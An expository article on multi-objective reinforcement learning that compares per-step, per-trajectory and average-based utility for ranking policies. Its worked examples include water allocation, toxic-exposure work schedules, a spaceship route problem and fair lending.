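# Comparing policies by whole trajectories and several criteria

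## Policies, trajectories and ways to score them

A policy is a rule that maps what a decision maker knows at the time to an action. A dam operator who opens the gates whenever the lake rises above a set mark follows a policy, and so does a bank that lends to every applicant above a certain credit score. Over months or years, the rule produces a trajectory, which is one complete sequence of situations and actions. Because chance enters at many points, such as whether rain falls or a borrower repays, one policy can lead to many different trajectories. Comparing policies by whole trajectories means running each candidate, usually in a simulation, and judging it by the trajectories it produces. The judgement normally rests on several criteria, each of which is one respect in which people judge policies, such as safety or cost, together with a way of measuring it.

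Most of the vocabulary comes from two fields. Multi-criteria decision analysis, a branch of operations research that goes back to the early 1960s, deals with choices in which the cheapest option is rarely the safest. Reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, deals with programs that learn by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. *A practical guide to multi-objective reinforcement learning and planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2022) sets out the basic definitions for the overlap between the two fields.

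### A commute, and the notation for it

One of their examples is planning a journey, with travel time, cost, comfort and reliability as criteria. A commuter's policy might be to take the train every morning unless the departure board shows a delay of more than ten minutes, and otherwise to take the bus. One morning's journey from door to door is a trajectory. Its return is the journey's total on each criterion, such as 47 minutes of travel time and 4 euros in cost. The value of the policy is its average return over all the mornings it could produce, so it also has one number per criterion.

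The formal model is a multi-objective Markov decision process. It consists of

- a set of states $S$ (where the commuter is, what the board shows) and a set of actions $A$;
- transition probabilities $p(s' \mid s, a)$, the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
- a reward function $\mathbf{r}(s,a)$, which assigns to each step a list of $m$ numbers, one per criterion;
- a distribution $\mu$ over starting states, and a discount factor $\gamma$, by which a reward $t$ steps ahead counts only $\gamma^t$ times as much as one now.

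"Markov" means that the chances of the next state depend on the present state and action alone. Costs enter with a minus sign, so that more is better on every criterion. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ states the probability of each action in each state; most practical policies put all the probability on one action. A trajectory is then a sequence $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots)$, and its probability is the product of the chances of its start, its actions and its transitions. With $\mathbf{R}_t$ for the rewards at step $t$, return and value are

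$$\mathbf{G} = \sum_t \gamma^t \mathbf{R}_t, \qquad \mathbf{v}^\pi = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\mathbf{G}\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over the trajectories that $\pi$ produces. For a course of events with a fixed end, $\gamma$ can simply be 1.

### What "one-step value" can mean

People who want to judge policies by whole trajectories often contrast this with judging them by "one-step value". That term can refer to three different quantities, and the contrast is fair for only one of them.

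It can mean the immediate reward $\mathbf{r}(s,a)$: the fare the commuter pays as she boards. Someone who chose by this alone would be short-sighted in the plain sense. It can also mean the estimated value of a single action, which for one criterion is

$$q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[G \mid S_0 = s, A_0 = a\right].$$

This is the commuter's estimate of how long the entire journey will take if she boards the bus now and keeps to her policy afterwards. It is the value of a single action, but it covers the rest of the trajectory. Sutton and Barto make the same distinction between reward and value in the *Introduction* to their textbook *Reinforcement Learning*: a state may always bring a low immediate reward and still have a high value, because states with high rewards regularly follow it. Ordinary value functions already account for later rewards, so a method that relies on them is not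 short-sighted unless someone sets the discount factor at or near zero.

The remaining meaning is a sum of per-step scores, where each score merges that step's several rewards into one number. This sum also covers the whole trajectory, but it scores each step separately, so a surplus tomorrow cannot offset a shortage today before scoring. The issue is therefore what gets added up, and whether the criteria are merged before or after the adding.

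### From several numbers to one

Some comparisons need no merging at all. Suppose the car takes 30 minutes on average and costs 9 euros, the train 45 minutes and 4 euros, the bus 50 minutes and 5 euros. The train beats the bus on both counts, so nobody who cares only about time and money has a reason to take the bus. In general a policy $\pi$ Pareto-dominates a policy $\pi'$ when

$$v_i^{\pi} \ge v_i^{\pi'} \text{ for every criterion } i, \quad \text{and} \quad v_i^{\pi} > v_i^{\pi'} \text{ for at least one.}$$

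The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other candidate dominates in this way. Here it contains the car and the train, and dominance cannot be used to choose between them.

That choice requires a utility function $u$, which turns scores on several criteria into one number. Hayes and colleagues require only that it be monotonically increasing, meaning that a gain on one criterion without a loss on another never lowers utility. The simplest kind is a weighted sum, $u(\mathbf{x}) = w_1x_1 + \ldots + w_mx_m$, in which each weight sets how much a given change on one criterion counts against changes on the others, though finding defensible weights is difficult.

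Weighted sums can miss policies on the Pareto front. For example, three policies with the values (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) all lie on the front. For any weights that add up to 1, one of the lopsided policies scores at least 5 and the balanced one scores 4, so no weighted sum favours the balanced policy. A decision maker who ranks policies by the lower of their two values would choose it. If a coin toss between the two lopsided policies is allowed, its average values are (5, 5), and the balanced policy is no longer on the front. Whether the coin toss is an improvement depends on whether anyone experiences the average rather than the result of a single toss.

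Some researchers doubt that separate criteria are necessary, since a designer can in principle combine them all into a single reward at the start. Hayes and colleagues reply that this requires knowing the utility function in advance, when it may be unknown, in dispute or about to change. An engineer choosing the reward for a reservoir would then have to guess at trade-offs that a government ought to decide. They add that combining the criteria loses information, and give the example of a robot that has smashed a vase and is asked why it did not swerve. With a single reward, the robot can report only that swerving had a value 3.451 lower. With separate criteria, it can report that swerving would almost certainly have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by 0.5%, and the owner can then dispute either the estimate or the priority. The reply is persuasive where several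 parties share a decision, but less so for a commuter who knows her own preferences.

### Three places to apply the utility function

Even with an agreed utility function, the ranking of policies can depend on when it comes into play. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, set three possibilities side by side. ("Scalarise", in the technical names, means to turn a list of numbers into one.)

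Per-step utility, or "returns of scalarised rewards" (RSR), computes utility at every step and then sums:

$$\text{RSR}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, u(\mathbf{R}_t)\right].$$

Per-trajectory utility, or "expected scalarised returns" (ESR), first adds up each trajectory, computes the utility of that return, and then averages over trajectories:

$$\text{ESR}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[u\left(\sum_t \gamma^t\, \mathbf{R}_t\right)\right] = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[u(\mathbf{G})\right].$$

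Utility of the average, or "scalarised expected returns" (SER), averages the returns first and computes utility once, at the very end:

$$\text{SER}(\pi) = u\left(\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\mathbf{G}\right]\right) = u(\mathbf{v}^\pi).$$

A small example shows how much these can differ. A water authority supplies two towns over two periods, without discounting, and defines utility as the amount the worse-off town gets. Under policy A, it tosses a coin once and gives the winning town 9 units in each period and the other town nothing. Under policy B, each town gets 2 units in each period. Under policy C, one town gets 8 units in the first period and the other gets 8 in the second.

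| Policy | Period 1 | Period 2 | RSR | ESR | SER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (9, 0) or (0, 9) | same as period 1 | 0 | 0 | **9** |
| B | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | **4** | 4 | 4 |
| C | (8, 0) | (0, 8) | 0 | **8** | 8 |

Per-step utility scores each period by the water that the worse-off town gets. Under A and C, one town gets no water in each period, so both periods score 0. Under B each period scores 2, for a total of 4, so B wins. Per-trajectory utility adds up each town's water over both periods before comparing the towns. C gives each town 8, B gives each town 4, and A gives one town 18 and the other 0, whichever way the coin lands, so C wins. Utility of the average takes the mean of each town's total over the two outcomes of the coin before comparing the towns. Under A each town can expect half of 18, which is 9, so A wins, even though one town is certain to get no water.

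All three results are calculated correctly. They differ because the formulas rest on different assumptions about what can compensate for what. If the towns cannot store water, a dry period is a disaster that later deliveries cannot repair, so B is the sensible choice even though it delivers only 8 units in total and C delivers 16. If both towns have large tanks, and the town that waits starts with some water in its tank, C is better. A makes sense if the authority repeats the whole exercise many times, with a fresh toss each time, and the towns can carry water or money from the good rounds to the bad ones.

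The disagreement vanishes when utility is a weighted sum. Multiplying by fixed weights and adding up can happen in any order, so the weights move freely through the sum over steps and through the average:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{R}_t\right] = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{G}\right] = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\mathbf{G}\right].$$

The left side is RSR, the middle ESR, the right SER. In *AETDICE* (2026), a paper on learning policies of this kind from recorded data, the same fact serves to reduce the problem to an ordinary one with the single reward $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}$. For the two towns, any weights that add up to 1 give A a score of 9, B a score of 4 and C a score of 8, under all three formulas. Policy A wins every time, and no adjustment of the weights can express an objection to leaving one town dry. To express it takes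 a nonlinear utility function such as the minimum, and with nonlinearity the order of operations begins to matter. (It also defeats the usual methods that find the best policy step by step, because the best next action comes to depend on what has already accumulated.)

Pareto dominance in its usual form compares policies by their averages, so screening with it is risky until an analyst knows which formula applies. Policies A, B and C have average values of (9, 9), (4, 4) and (8, 8), so A dominates the other two. An analyst who kept only the Pareto front would discard B and C before considering which formula suits the case. In the preprint of their guide, Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) noted that nobody had yet defined a corresponding set of candidates for per-trajectory utility. Mertens and colleagues point to work from 2023 that compares entire distributions of returns and in theory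 retains every policy that could be best under either ESR or SER.

### Which formula fits

Mertens and colleagues give a typical case for each way of scoring. A company that processes large numbers of videos a day cares about average power use, throughput and delay, so utility of the average fits. A patient goes through a treatment once, and a good average outcome among other patients does not help her if her own is bad, so per-trajectory utility fits. When a car hits things, the risk of injury rises steeply with the force of each impact, and many light bumps do not amount to one heavy crash, so per-step utility fits.

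In *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) show that the question of whether to average before or after applying the utility arises even with one criterion. A mining company sells each unit of ore at price $d$ but has promised its customers a certain amount. If the total falls short, it pays a penalty $p$ and loses reputation worth $h$. Its utility is $d$ times the total, minus $p + h$ if there is a shortfall. If the company applies this formula to the average total, a risky plan can appear to avoid penalties, because its high-output outcomes pull the average above the promised amount. If it applies the formula to each possible total before averaging, the result includes the penalties for shortfalls.

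As a rule of thumb, Hayes and colleagues suggest per-trajectory utility for a policy that someone will carry out once or a few times, and utility of the average for one that runs many times. This rule can mislead in their own example of a commuter. If the employer is flexible, early days make up for late ones, so the average is what counts. If the employer fines every late arrival, each morning counts separately. Suppose the drive takes 20 minutes on four mornings out of five and 70 on the fifth, the train always takes 35, and the fine applies to anything above 40. The drive averages 30 minutes, so utility of the average favours the car and registers no fines, but the driver pays one every week. The commuter travels every day under both employers, so the right criterion here depends on whether a good run can make up for a bad one rather than on the number of repetitions.

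### Five criteria

Safety, equity, robustness, interpretability and feasibility recur wherever people compare policies for serious purposes. The first three are properties of what happens when someone follows the policy, so trajectories are the place to measure them. Kochenderfer and colleagues (2022), in the chapter *Policy Validation*, give the general form: choose any function $f_{\text{traj}}$ of a complete trajectory, and score the policy by its average,

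$$f(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\tau\left[f_{\text{traj}}(\tau)\right].$$

A sum of step scores is a special case of a trajectory score. RSR and ESR both average a score over trajectories. SER with a nonlinear utility generally can't be written this way, because it doesn't assign scores to individual trajectories. Instead of the average, an analyst worried about bad luck can report the fifth percentile or the mean of all scores below it.

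Safety is the likelihood and severity of harm during a trajectory. In the chapter's main example, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend, $f_{\text{traj}}$ is 1 if the aircraft collide and 0 otherwise, so $f(\pi)$ is the probability of a collision. Such probabilities are hard to estimate precisely. Ten thousand simulated encounters contained three collisions, which gives an estimate of 0.0003 with a 95% confidence interval from slightly below zero to about 0.0006.

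Equity concerns how benefits and burdens fall on different people or groups, and assessments of it depend on when they are made. *Remembering to Be Fair* (2023) gives the example of dividing 24 doughnuts among three children. If each child in turn receives eight, the shares are unequal until the end. The paper therefore defines fairness at the end of a trajectory, at regular intervals, at every moment, or at chosen points, such as after the first dozen doughnuts. *SCALES* (2022) offers a similar choice in an example of health subsidies for two recipients over ten steps. One version of its fairness constraint (a requirement that a policy must meet whatever its other merits) limits the disparity at every step. The other limits it only across the whole trajectory, so a policy can satisfy it while exceeding the limit at some steps.

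Robustness is how well a policy's performance holds up across many futures or disturbances, where a future is one set of assumptions about the outside world. Measuring it requires a batch of trajectories for each future. Kochenderfer and colleagues computed the best collision-avoidance advice for aircraft that can change their vertical speed by 1 metre per second every second, then tested it on aircraft that can manage only a quarter of that. In some situations the risk of collision rose markedly because the aircraft took longer to reach the advised vertical speed.

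Interpretability, the ease with which people can understand a policy and foresee what it will do, depends partly on the rule as written. A policy may be a short table or the output of a long computation. The same chapter compares a simple rule, which issues advice when the other aircraft is within 50 metres of altitude and 30 seconds of a possible collision, with an optimised policy that also takes account of vertical speed. The simple rule is easy to state, but the optimised policy was much safer while issuing advice at about the same rate, so in this case there was a trade-off between interpretability and safety. Trajectories also matter for interpretability, because a rule that is easy to read can have consequences that are hard to foresee.

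Feasibility is whether the people responsible can carry out the policy with the powers, money and equipment they have. It also depends partly on the rule itself. Hayes and colleagues remark that patients would probably object to a treatment policy that picks medicines at random, however good its average results, and the losing town might object to policy A for the same reason. If the law forbids allocating water by lot, no simulation is needed to show that policy A is infeasible. Policy C could be legal and still fail in the second period if the reservoir then holds less than the 8 units the second town is waiting for.

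## A work schedule with toxic exposure

Choosing between per-step utility (RSR), per-trajectory utility (ESR) and utility of the average (SER) is easiest when only one timescale matters. Mertens and colleagues built an example in which several do. A small company has three employees certified to handle toxic substances and three tasks that someone must do every day. Toxicologists distinguish between acute exposure (within 24 hours), sub-acute exposure (up to 28 days), sub-chronic exposure (up to about 90 days) and chronic exposure. A dose that is harmless once may do damage if repeated daily for a month, and a level of exposure that is tolerable for a month may be harmful if it continues for years. The employer therefore has reason to apply RSR to the day, ESR to the month and SER to the long-run average.

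### Doses by hand

A policy in this example assigns the employees to the tasks each day, and a trajectory is a month of 30 days. An employee with skill $S$ who does a task with toxicity $T$ takes in $(1-S)\,T$ units that day, plus or minus some random noise. The skills are 0.75, 0.60 and 0.2, and the toxicities are 70, 25 and 10, which gives these average daily doses:

| | Task 1 (70) | Task 2 (25) | Task 3 (10) |
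|---|---|---|---|
| Employee 1 (0.75) | 17.5 | 6.25 | 2.5 |
| Employee 2 (0.60) | 28 | 10 | 4 |
| Employee 3 (0.2) | 56 | 20 | 8 |

The critical levels of exposure are 25 units a day and 400 a month. Of the three employees, only employee 1 can do task 1 without exceeding the daily level, with an exposure of 17.5 units. But 30 days of this task would expose employee 1 to 525 units, well above the monthly level.

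Rotation can spread the burden, but no rotation keeps all three employees below 400. Dividing a person's dose by $1-S$ gives back the toxicity of the task, and the three toxicities add up to 105 every day, whoever does what. For the monthly totals $D_1$, $D_2$ and $D_3$ this means

$$\frac{D_1}{0.25} + \frac{D_2}{0.40} + \frac{D_3}{0.80} = 30 \times 105 = 3150.$$

With 400 units each, the left side would come to only 3100. If all three receive the same dose, it is about 406.

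The levels are not hard limits, though. They are the midpoints of two sigmoid (S-shaped) curves,

$$u_{\text{day}}(d) = \frac{1}{1+e^{0.5(d-25)}}, \qquad u_{\text{month}}(D) = \frac{1}{1+e^{0.02(D-400)}},$$

which fall from almost 1 at low doses to almost 0 at high ones. Each utility is the sum over the three employees, so 3 is the maximum. RSR uses the daily curve. ESR applies the monthly curve to each month's totals, and SER applies it to the average monthly totals. Mertens and colleagues also define a combined score, which multiplies the average daily utility by the ESR and SER utilities.

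Three schedules illustrate these scores. In the fixed schedule, employee 1 always does task 1, employee 2 does task 2 and employee 3 does task 3. The rotation follows that pattern for 6 days, swaps employees 2 and 3 for 14 days, and swaps employees 1 and 2 for 10 days. In the third schedule, employee 3 does task 1 every day, employee 1 does task 2 and employee 2 does task 3.

| Schedule | Monthly doses (employees 1, 2, 3) | Daily utility | Monthly utility | Combined |
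|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 525, 300, 240 | **2.98** | 1.92 | **10.9** |
| Rotation | 413, 396, 408 | 2.68 | 1.42 | 5.4 |
| Employee 3 always on task 1 | 188, 120, 1680 | 2.00 | **1.98** | 7.9 |

These figures leave out the noise. Without it, every month resembles the average month, so ESR and SER coincide. Roughly allowing for the noise lowers the numbers but doesn't change the winner in any column.

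### The schedules that the programs learned

Mertens and colleagues trained a different learning program for each way of scoring. The RSR program kept people on the tasks that suited their skill, much like the fixed schedule. The ESR program rotated people so that all three monthly totals stayed near 400, although exposure exceeded the daily level on some days. Under SER, employees 1 and 2 rotated and stayed below 400 on average, while employee 3, the least experienced, had the highest exposure, which Mertens and colleagues call "sacrificing" employee 3. For the combined score, they used an evolution strategy, a heuristic that generates random variations of a policy and moves towards those that score better. The resulting schedule put employee 3 on the most toxic task even more often than the SER schedule did.

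They take the sacrifice as a sign that the problem is too hard, and conclude that the employer needs more staff or better protection. The equation above confirms that three people cannot all stay below 400. But making that possible would not be enough to rule out the sacrifice. If the toxicity of task 1 fell from 70 to 68, a schedule could keep everyone at or just under 400, with a monthly utility of about 1.5. Sacrificing employee 3 would still score higher, at about 1.98.

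The sigmoid curve favours concentrating the exposure on one person here because someone at 600 units already scores only 0.02. Raising that person's dose to 1680 barely lowers their score, and the lower doses raise the other two people's scores by far more. The sigmoid favours spreading the doses as evenly as possible, as Mertens and colleagues expected, only where everyone can stay well below the steep part of the curve.

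Multiplying the scores for the different timescales does not help either. The product is meant to work like a logical "and", so that a poor score on one timescale lowers the whole product. However, each score is a sum over employees, so the other two can make up for employee 3, and each score is still about 2 out of 3 when employee 3 is sacrificed. Multiplying the three employees' monthly utilities instead gives 0.105 for the rotation, 0.064 for the fixed schedule and practically zero for the sacrifice.

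As evidence about what each formula recommends, the learned schedules are weak. Each program ran with only three random seeds, and because every formula had its own algorithm, differences between schedules may come from the algorithms. The table gives a more specific reason for doubt. Balancing the doses near 400, as the ESR program did, scores well below a sacrifice on the ESR program's own measure, and the fixed schedule beats the sacrifice on the combined score. If the published formulas are the ones the programs used, at least two of the programs missed better schedules. (Mertens and colleagues also describe employees as safe under RSR, but employee 1 receives 525 units a month on the fixed schedule.)

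The central claim doesn't depend on the programs. Simple arithmetic shows that daily and monthly utility rank the schedules differently, and an employer who looks at only one of these utilities will overlook a harm. Mertens and colleagues suspect that such problems are common and mention radiotherapy, where doctors limit the dose per session to spare healthy tissue, but the total must be high enough to kill the tumour.

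### Why planning step by step breaks down

Most methods for finding a good policy rely on the Bellman recursion. For a single reward, it defines the value of a state under the best policy by the values of the states that can follow:

$$V(s) = \max_a \Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \Big].$$

A planner can begin with the last day, work out the best action in each state, and move backwards one day at a time. The planner doesn't need to know how the process reached a state, because rewards already received add the same amount to every option.

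A nonlinear utility of the total removes that convenience. Let $\mathbf{R}^-$ be the return accrued so far and $\mathbf{R}^+$ the return still to come. Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance*, express the problem as an inequality, which without discounting reads

$$\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[u(\mathbf{R}^- + \mathbf{R}^+)\right] \neq u(\mathbf{R}^-) + \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[u(\mathbf{R}^+)\right].$$

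On the monthly curve, the utility lost from a day's exposure depends on the exposure before it. Suppose employee 1 does task 1 for a day and takes in 17.5 units. If her total so far is 100, her monthly utility falls by 0.001. If it is 380, her utility falls by 0.086, and if it is 700, by less than 0.001. No fixed daily penalty can therefore be right, even for the same task and dose.

The best action can change too. *AETDICE* gives an example with two criteria, in which utility is the sum of the logarithms of the two totals, so maximising it means maximising their product. The three available actions add (9, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 9). If both totals start at zero, the products are 9, 16 and 9, and the second action is best. If an earlier step has already added (2, 0), the state looks the same, but the totals become (11, 1), (6, 4) and (3, 9), with products of 11, 24 and 27, and the third action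 is best.

For ESR there is a repair, which is to make the accrued return part of the state. The scheduler then knows who is on which task and also how much each person has taken in this month. With that information, *AETDICE* replaces the ordinary reward at each step with the change in utility that the step causes,

$$\tilde r_t = u(\mathbf{R}_t^- + \mathbf{r}_t) - u(\mathbf{R}_t^-).$$

Over a trajectory, the intermediate terms cancel, and the sum equals the utility of the final total plus a constant. The Bellman recursion and standard algorithms work again, but the set of states is much larger. With three employees, each assignment is now paired with every combination of three running totals, and a program has to learn what to do in each of these states.

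### A plan that stops looking best part-way

The same fix does not work for SER. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (Ding, Vamplew and colleagues, 2024) studies a small example in which a spaceship carries cargo from planet A to planet B and returns with the payment. On each leg, the ship can take an indirect route, which is slow but always succeeds, or a direct route, which is faster but succeeds 90% of the time. The owner wants the fastest policy whose average success rate is at least 88%. The ship can also teleport, but that succeeds only 85% of the time, which is too low to meet the owner's requirement.

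| Outward leg | Return leg | Success rate | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | Indirect | 1.00 | 22.0 |
| Indirect | Direct | 0.90 | 19.9 |
| **Direct** | **Indirect** | **0.90** | **14.5** |
| Direct | Direct | 0.81 | 12.6 |

The best policy is to go out directly and come back indirectly. Once the ship reaches B, the direct route back succeeds 90% of the time and takes 7.9 units of time on average, while the indirect route always succeeds and takes 10. Both meet the threshold and the direct route is faster, so returning indirectly no longer looks best. But if every ship that reaches B returns directly, only 81% of voyages succeed.

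The calculation at B leaves out the voyages that failed on the way there. Those voyages still count towards the average, so the right choice at B depends on what happens to ships that never arrive. The accrued return does not contain this information, since every ship at B has the same record of success so far. ESR avoids this problem once the state includes the accrued return, because it scores each trajectory independently of the others.

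Whether the crew should stick to the plan depends on whose outcome matters. The owner of a large fleet has promised a success rate across all voyages, so the owner needs captains to follow the original plan. A captain who cares only about the present voyage can reasonably treat the risk from the first leg as past. Unless the owner can make the captain follow the plan, SER may recommend one that nobody will carry out.

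In experiments by Ding and colleagues, a standard learning program had this problem. It found the best policy in only 1 of 20 runs, and in 13 runs it ended with the indirect route out and the direct route back. When they gradually reduced the learning rate to zero, which removes most of the noise in the program's estimates, all 20 runs ended with that worse policy. The program would choose the direct route at B in any case, so it could keep the average above the threshold only by taking the safe, indirect route out.

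They then added a penalty for failure. This raised the number of successful runs to 10 of 20, and to 20 of 20 with the falling learning rate. But when an extra stop on the direct route out delayed the penalty, the number fell back to 0 of 20. A program that also tracked average results across all voyages succeeded in 15 runs. Careful reward design can solve a particular case, but it is not a general remedy.

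### Which preferences a step reward can express

A designer cannot always get the desired behaviour by finding a different step-by-step reward to sum. The reward hypothesis, proposed by the reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton, holds that all goals and purposes can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) tested this in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* for rewards that depend only on the current step. They proved that some tasks have no matching reward for each of three ways to specify a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories.

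One of their examples has the same structure as a simple rule for the company: over two days, an employee should do the toxic task exactly once. Let the rewards be $x_1$ and $x_0$ for doing and not doing it on the first day, and $y_1$ and $y_0$ on the second. Then

$$(x_1 + y_0) + (x_0 + y_1) = (x_1 + y_1) + (x_0 + y_0).$$

If the two acceptable schedules on the left both have the highest possible value, the two on the right must too, although one involves double exposure and the other leaves the task undone. Another of their examples is a robot on a grid that may go in any direction as long as it always moves the same way. No reward based on its position alone can make exactly those four policies the best. A reward could penalise turns if the state recorded the previous move, so adding some history to the state solves the problem here too.

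Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and under nearly all conditions found some sets that no reward could express. Rewards could express a smaller share of the sets when the acceptable policies were less alike. They also give an efficient algorithm that constructs a suitable reward for a given task and environment, or determines that none exists.

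Two later papers examine what a person's preferences must be like for the reward hypothesis to hold. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) derives the conditions from the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard assumptions behind expected utility, and one new axiom, without confirming or refuting the hypothesis. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that, as a consequence, a reward cannot encode goals that involve incomparable options or values without a common measure. An employer who holds that no gain in output can offset an injury therefore has preferences that a reward cannot encode.

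SER with a nonlinear utility also departs from the axioms because it can rank a lottery above the best of its outcomes, which expected utility never does. In the example from *AETDICE*, with nothing accrued beforehand, an even chance of (9, 1) or (1, 9) has an average of (5, 5), whose product is 25. SER therefore ranks this lottery above a guaranteed (4, 4), whose product is 16, even though (4, 4) beats both of the lottery's possible outcomes, which each have a product of 9.

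Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 ways of specifying an objective by the rankings of policies that each can express. They found that SER can express every ranking that ESR can. This is consistent with the examples above, where the two formulas disagree, because the examples use the same rewards and utility function for both, while the result lets the designer choose new ones for SER. With one reward component for each possible transition, the averages give how often a policy makes each transition, and a suitable function of those frequencies can reproduce the ESR ranking. The result is of little practical use to an employer with three dose counts and a fixed curve. Subramani and colleagues conclude that no formalism is both the most expressive and easy to optimise, and they considered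 only policies that depend on nothing but the current state.

### Comparing whole distributions

An analyst who does not know the utility function may want to screen the policies first, but comparing averages can discard the policy that is best under ESR, as the two towns showed. Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues give a case in which the discarded option is the riskier one, with two lotteries and the utility $x_1^2 + x_2^2$. The first lottery gives (4, 3) or (2, 3) with equal probability. The second gives (1, 3) with probability 0.9 and (10, 2) with probability 0.1. The first has the better average on both criteria and the higher value under SER, 18 to 12.02. The second has the higher value under ESR, 19.4 to 19, because squaring turns its rare outcome of 10 into 100.

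They therefore propose to compare entire distributions. With one criterion, $X$ has first-order stochastic dominance over $Y$ when

$$P(X > z) \ge P(Y > z) \quad \text{for every level } z.$$

If $X$ is at least as likely as $Y$ to exceed any given level, $X$'s expected utility is at least as high under any increasing utility function. Hayes and colleagues extend this idea to several criteria as ESR dominance, and call the policies that no other policy dominates the ESR set. This fills the gap noted in the first version of the practical guide. In the example of the two towns, the coin toss no longer eliminates the policy of taking turns, because the coin toss has a 50% chance of leaving any given town with nothing.

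Using several criteria complicates the guarantee. Suppose one policy yields (1, 1) or (0, 0) with equal probability and another yields (1, 0) or (0, 1). The first is at least as likely to exceed any given pair of levels on both criteria at once, but someone who cares only about the better of the two results would choose the second. Comparing distributions also rules out fewer policies than comparing averages, so the decision maker may be left with a long list of candidates.

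### ESR and SER in one framework

Until recently, researchers developed separate methods for ESR and SER. *AETDICE* places both in one formula,

$$J(\pi) = G\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[F(\mathbf{G}^\pi)\right]\big),$$

where $\mathbf{G}^\pi$ is the return of a trajectory, $F$ transforms it before the averaging, and $G$ combines the averages afterwards. If only $F$ is nonlinear, the result is ESR. If only $G$ is, the result is SER. Both can also be nonlinear, which allows one function to protect individual trajectories and the other to keep a balance between the averages.

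In one simulation, a taxi had 50 time steps to serve two groups of passengers in distant parts of a grid. The ESR policy served both groups in every run, while the SER policy served only one group per run, sometimes one and sometimes the other, so it balanced them only across runs. At step 25 of one run, after three trips for the first group, the ESR policy switched to the second group and the SER policy continued with the first. Mixtures of the two criteria produced behaviour in between, in proportions that depended on a single parameter.

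The toxic work schedule almost fits this framework. Daily utility can be an additional reward, the monthly curve belongs in $F$, and the long-run curve belongs in $G$. But the method requires $G$ to be concave, so that each further improvement counts for no more than the one before, and a sigmoid violates this at high doses. Someone far above 400 gains little from the first reductions in exposure and more from later ones. To use the method, the employer would have to replace the long-run curve with one that keeps penalising additional exposure, which would also remove the incentive to stop protecting a person who is already over the limit.

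*AETDICE* also learns from recorded data without experimenting, which suits a workplace with toxic substances. But the records must cover the relevant combinations of state and accrued return. For the company, these include cases where employees kept working after their monthly total passed 400, and a responsible employer should have few such records.

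## Equity in lending, now and later

A loan can change the borrower's credit risk, whereas a day on the toxic task adds to an employee's exposure but does not change her skill. Repaying lowers that risk and defaulting raises it, so a bank's policy this year affects who qualifies next year. A policy can therefore treat two groups of applicants equally today and still leave the poorer group further behind.

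### One round of feedback

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, built a simple model of this effect. Each applicant has a credit score $x$ and repays with probability $\rho(x)$, which rises with the score. The bank earns $u_+$ on a repaid loan and $u_-$, a negative amount, on a default. The borrower's score changes by $c_+$ after repayment and by $c_-$ after default, while rejected applicants keep their scores. On average, a loan to someone with score $x$ brings the bank and the borrower

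$$u(x) = u_+\,\rho(x) + u_-\,(1-\rho(x)), \qquad \Delta(x) = c_+\,\rho(x) + c_-\,(1-\rho(x)).$$

If a share $f_j(x)$ of group $j$ has score $x$, and the policy approves a share $\pi_j(x)$ of them, the group's average score changes by

$$\Delta\mu_j = \sum_x f_j(x)\,\pi_j(x)\,\Delta(x).$$

In their calculations with real credit scores, Liu and colleagues assume that a score rises by 75 points after repayment and falls by 150 after default. A loan then raises the borrower's expected score if the chance of repayment is above two thirds. If a default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns, the bank needs a chance above four fifths. Borrowers whose chance of repayment is between two thirds and four fifths would gain on average from loans that lose the bank money. Liu and colleagues also assume that the bank always requires a higher chance of repayment than the borrower needs to gain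 on average. Under that assumption, a bank that pursues only profit never lowers a group's average score.

They compare three rules. Under each, the bank makes as much profit as the rule allows:

- maximum profit, with no further condition;
- equal lending rates, also called demographic parity, under which the same share of each group gets a loan;
- equal opportunity, under which the same share of each group gets a loan among those who would repay.

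A small example shows how the rules differ. Group H has higher scores and 1,000 members, and group L has 300 members. One unit of profit is what the bank earns on one repaid loan.

| Score | Chance of repayment | Profit per loan | Score change per loan | Members of H | Members of L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | 0.9 | +0.5 | +52.5 | 600 | 30 |
| 650 | 0.7 | −0.5 | +7.5 | 200 | 60 |
| 550 | 0.5 | −1.5 | −37.5 | 100 | 150 |
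| 450 | 0.2 | −3.0 | −105 | 100 | 60 |

The best policy for the bank under each rule has these results:

| Rule | Loans to H | Loans to L | Profit | Average score, H | Average score, L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | 600 | 30 | 315 | +31.5 | +5.25 |
| Equal lending rates | 600 | 180 | 150 | +31.5 | **−4.5** |
| Equal opportunity | 369 | 90 | 169 | +19.4 | +6.75 |
| Highest average score for L | 600 | 90 | 285 | +31.5 | +6.75 |

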